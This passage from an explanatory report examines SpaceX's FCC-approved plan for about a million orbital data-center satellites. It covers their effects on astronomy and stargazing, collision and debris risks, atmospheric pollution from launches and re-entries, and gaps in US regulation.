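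In SpaceX's sample layout, however, about 78,000 of the sun-synchronous satellites would be above the horizon at once for someone directly under the rings. Using smaller satellites also doesn't reduce the total reflected light. Supplying 5 gigawatts would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites, whose panels would cover 25 square kilometers in total, more than Marcy's single array.

*Rings in the Sky* models the satellites described in the companies' filings, assuming each has a total area of 800 square meters, the figure SpaceX gave the FCC. It finds that, without dimming or firm limits on numbers, visible satellites could outnumber visible stars at some times of night. In the most extreme case, there would be 100 times as many satellites as stars visible, Scientific American reports. SpaceX has since told the FCC that each satellite might be larger than the model assumes, with an area of 1,500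 square meters.

### What telescopes would lose

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimates for telescopes that Marcy's paper lacks. The researchers simulated a year of 998,240 satellites, arranged as in SpaceX's sample layout, passing over the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Rubin is especially likely to catch passing satellites because it photographs large areas of sky in exposures of about 30 seconds.

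The team calculated which satellites would cross each planned exposure and whether they would be in sunlight, then estimated their brightness and the damage to the image. Up to 80 percent of exposures would contain at least one bright streak on the worst nights, and about 20 percent would on average over the year. A streak spoils only part of an image, so the loss of data is smaller. On a typical night, Rubin would lose 5 to 10 percent of its pixels near twilight. Scattered light from the satellites would also make a moonless twilight sky more than eleven times as bright.

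These figures depend on the satellite's design. Jangid and colleagues assume 400 kilowatts of solar panels, with 2.8 times the area of AI1's. They also assume the panels are tilted 20 degrees away from the Sun toward the ground, which makes mirror-like glints more likely to reach observers. The brightest glints reach magnitude 2 to 4. Glints from AI1's smaller panels would be about one magnitude fainter but still visible to the naked eye.

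The team found widespread streaks throughout the year even with only a tenth of the constellation in orbit. This matters because SpaceX may never launch all one million satellites. In *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026), Caleb Henry of the market research firm Quilty Space says that companies may ask for more satellites than they will fly so they don't have to raise the number later.

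### How far SpaceX can dim its satellites

SpaceX has promised to make its satellites fainter, and in its March reply to critics it set a goal of magnitude 7, too faint for most people to see. It is testing ways to shade or turn the satellites' bodies, radiators and panels so that they reflect less light toward the ground. It has also begun working with Rubin, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US astronomy.

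Dimming the satellites could make them much harder to see. Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, simulated the constellations with satellites dimmed as Starlink's are. According to Scientific American, the brilliant rings turned into faint dots barely visible in the evening sky.

But magnitude 7 isn't strict enough for the orbits SpaceX has in mind. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends it for satellites up to 550 kilometers. Above that, the recommended limit is

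7 + 2.5 × log₁₀(height ÷ 550 km).

Higher satellites cross the sky more slowly, so their light falls on each part of a telescope's detector for longer, and they need to be fainter to compensate. The IAU's brightness limit at 1,000 kilometers is about magnitude 7.65, and a satellite at magnitude 7 would be 1.8 times as bright as that. The IAU also recommends staying below 600 kilometers, but every satellite in SpaceX's sample layout is above 680 kilometers.

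SpaceX's record also gives reason for caution. *Rings in the Sky* credits it with real efforts to dim Starlink but finds that satellites in general remain much brighter than the IAU's limit. AI1 has nearly six times the panel area of the Starlink satellites Marcy used. Turning the panels away from the Sun to dim the satellite reduces its power, and darker surfaces absorb more heat, which is a problem because its radiator is already small.

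No coating can hide the radiators' infrared light, which some telescopes are built to detect. SpaceX acknowledges that no widely accepted limits exist for this light and says it will help NSF develop some.

The American Astronomical Society, the main US organization of professional astronomers, told the FCC that nothing in SpaceX's reply resolved the harm to federally funded telescopes. When the FCC approved the constellation on 25 November, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The society expects the decision to undermine decades of federal spending on observatories and the public's ability to enjoy the night sky. The simulations support its concern about telescopes even if SpaceX succeeds in dimming the satellites, because a satellite too faint for the eye to see can still ruin part of an image. The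 damage to ordinary stargazing is less certain and depends mainly on whether SpaceX meets its dimming goal.

### Where the orbits cross

Nearly every company that plans orbital data centers favors dawn-dusk orbits, so their satellites would crowd into the same part of space. Any two orbits at the same height cross at two points, just as two lines of longitude meet at the poles. If two companies choose slightly different local times for their dawn-dusk orbits, the orbits will cross near the poles.

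Cowboy Space's filing suggests a ring of satellites that crosses the equator at 6:48 a.m. local time. A SpaceX ring that crosses at 6:00 would be turned about 12 degrees from it. The two rings would meet near the poles, where satellites at the same height would pass each other at about 1.5 kilometers a second, faster than a rifle bullet.

Rings that run in opposite directions are more dangerous. A dawn-dusk satellite can travel north on either the morning or the evening side of the Earth. Because the orbits are tilted slightly away from the poles, a ring of each kind would form a narrow X, and their satellites would meet almost head-on above the equator at around 15 kilometers a second. *Rings in the Sky* infers that Blue Origin will avoid this by alternating the direction from one height to the next.

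SpaceX's sample layout also relies on height to keep satellites apart. Its lower sun-synchronous group has 22 rings stacked less than 2 kilometers apart, each with 11,131 satellites. The rings don't cross as long as every satellite stays at its height. But a dead satellite in the top ring would slowly sink through the other 21. In the groups tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, 30 rings share each height, so a satellite crosses each of the other 29 twice per orbit, and SpaceX would have to time those crossings precisely.

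SpaceX replies that its satellites would take up only 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. That figure is correct if each orbital ring is treated as a tube 1 kilometer across. But it doesn't measure the risk of collision, which depends on how often the satellites' paths cross and how reliably they avoid each other.

### Avoidance, dead satellites and the 99 percent problem

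SpaceX reported to the FCC that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 maneuvers to avoid other objects in the six months to the end of May 2025, or about 800 a day for a fleet of roughly 7,000. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would make more than 100,000 a day. Many of Starlink's maneuvers are precautionary, since SpaceX moves its satellites even when the chance of a collision is extremely low. It also publishes their expected paths about once an hour so that other operators can avoid them.

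This system works well for Starlink. In March SpaceX had more than 10,000 working satellites in orbit and just one that was inactive. However, Starlink flies low enough for the atmosphere to pull a dead satellite down within a few years. At 1,000 kilometers the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay up for decades or centuries. SpaceX plans to release its data centers at low altitude and check them before raising them to their final orbits, which would catch early failures but not later ones.

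Ordinary safety standards also allow too many failures at this scale. Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) points out that if 99 percent of a million satellites were disposed of successfully, up to 10,000 would not be. If each satellite had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, there would be about 1,000 collisions. These are the failures the standards would permit, not forecasts, and SpaceX says it will do much better. But it would launch another million satellites every five years or so, and each new set would bring the same risks.

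Marcy describes how one collision could produce thousands of fragments that hit more satellites, in a runaway cascade known as the Kessler syndrome. A 1-kilogram fragment hitting at 10 kilometers a second would carry 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. In *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the astrophysicist Adam Becker also warned of a cascade, though he considers the million-satellite plan a fantasy that will never happen.

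NASA, which Isaacman runs, shares some of these concerns. It asked about debris, disposal and whether launches could still get through, and warned that the laser links might disturb sensitive instruments on other spacecraft. SpaceX has promised to coordinate with NASA on all of these issues.

*To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), the Secure World Foundation's report on orbital data centers, recommends that the FCC approve such constellations in stages, grant only parts of applications and refuse exemptions from its rules. It also recommends a separate inquiry, with help from NASA and other agencies, into the combined effects of very large constellations. In its filing on SpaceX's plan, the foundation also says the company should have to meet clear safety benchmarks before it expands.

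The FCC followed only some of this advice. It deferred part of the decision on disposal, but it authorized up to the full million satellites at once, while the foundation wanted a limit that would rise only as SpaceX proved its satellites safe. The FCC's deadlines also push SpaceX to launch more. SpaceX says it will start with far fewer satellites and expand in phases. If it does, the effect would be much the same as the limit the foundation wanted.

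### About 550 satellites burning up each day

If its satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day, and the old ones would mostly burn up in the atmosphere. At 2.1 tons each, they would total about 1,150 tons a day. Meteoroids, which contain a different mix of elements, bring in about 50 tons a day by NASA's estimate.

When a satellite burns up, much of its metal turns into tiny particles high in the atmosphere. In 2023 Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported finding aluminum and other metals from spacecraft in about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. Aluminum oxide particles might speed up reactions that destroy ozone, but scientists don't yet know how large the effect would be.

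SpaceX notes that the FCC has already examined this problem and found no significant effect, partly because European Space Agency studies called the impact negligible compared with other human activities. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's conclusion. But that case concerned 7,500 Starlink satellites, which would produce about four re-entries a day. The finding doesn't automatically apply to more than a hundred times as many satellites, which may also be heavier.

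SpaceX accepts that the science has gaps. It is working with NSF to improve models of what happens when satellites burn up, and plans to time some re-entries so that researchers can measure the results.

The Center for Space Environmentalism (CSE) told the FCC that keeping a million satellites in orbit would require nearly daily launches that put tons of soot into the stratosphere. Soot there absorbs sunlight and can stay for years because there is no rain to wash it out. CSE's launch rate is too low for AI1, because replacing 550 satellites a day, with 47 on each Starship, would take about 12 flights a day.

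SpaceX argues that reusable rockets pollute less for each ton they carry. It also cites a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that launches at the time reduced total stratospheric ozone by much less than 0.1 percent. That finding is weak evidence about the effect of thousands of Starship flights a year.

SpaceX has a better argument on carbon dioxide. Each Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane, which produces about 2,750 tons of carbon dioxide. Twelve flights a day would release about 12 million tons a year, while generating the constellation's 120 gigawatts from today's US grid would release more than 300 million. The comparison leaves out emissions from making the satellites and rockets, and data centers on the ground could also use cleaner power. Still, soot and metal particles are a more serious objection to the plan than carbon dioxide from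 the launches.

Some satellites might never burn up, because SpaceX's application also proposed sending old ones to higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun, and mentioned recycling them in space. Disposal orbits would keep metal out of the atmosphere, but the Secure World Foundation warns that satellites left in long-lived orbits could fill regions that are still fairly empty. It adds that nobody knows how to recover a satellite that fails on its way to an orbit around the Sun.

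### Who regulates the effects

The FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had made the same argument about satellite brightness in March. Other agencies handle some of these effects.

| Effect | US agency responsible | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution from launches | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Reviews environmental effects when it licenses launches |
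| Collisions and debris | FCC | Reviews debris plans when it licenses satellites |
| Metal from satellites burning up | None with clear authority | NASA and NSF can study it |
| Satellite brightness | None | NSF and NASA can make voluntary agreements with companies |

The FCC's role in preventing collisions is in dispute. According to Shi and Christensen, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee have accused the agency of exceeding its authority over space safety. The FAA licenses re-entries only for vehicles designed to come back largely intact, such as Starship, so a satellite that burns up doesn't need a re-entry license.

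In July, the environmental groups DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER asked the FCC for a single review of all orbital data center plans in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). They made the request under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them.

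SpaceX says NEPA doesn't apply because satellites operate outside the United States. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER, 2026) replies that skyglow and the loss of the night sky affect people inside the country. CSE makes a similar point about soot from launches at US sites, and argues that the law doesn't let the FCC consider a satellite's time in orbit separately from its launch and re-entry. These arguments are reasonable because the effects that worry critics most occur in the air and sky above the United States.

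In a case over Starlink, the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the FCC's refusal to require an environmental review. Opponents could argue that a million satellites is a very different case, but the FCC made that harder in September by exempting space activities from some environmental rules. Even if they won, the effect would be limited, because NEPA requires an agency to study the harm but doesn't stop it from approving the project.

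The FCC can also include a company's commitments in its license. In July it licensed Reflect Orbital, which wants to put mirrors in space to light up the ground at night. The agency said its rules did not address the protection of optical astronomy, but the license includes the company's commitment to coordinate with NASA and NSF, AIP reports. Such a commitment can protect particular observatories without giving the FCC the power to limit brightness.

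The Department of Commerce is the most likely agency to take on the rest. An executive order directed it to develop a way to authorize space activities that don't fit existing rules, and its Office of Space Commerce proposed a certification process in March 2026. But the process is voluntary, and the House has not advanced a bill to give the office authority to regulate these activities. Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* describes a decade of failed attempts in Washington to decide who should write the rules.

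The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, but international law provides little enforcement. Some astronomers hope that the International Court of Justice will give an advisory opinion on the spread of satellites, according to *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026). Such an opinion would not bind the United States, but campaigners could cite it in national courts.
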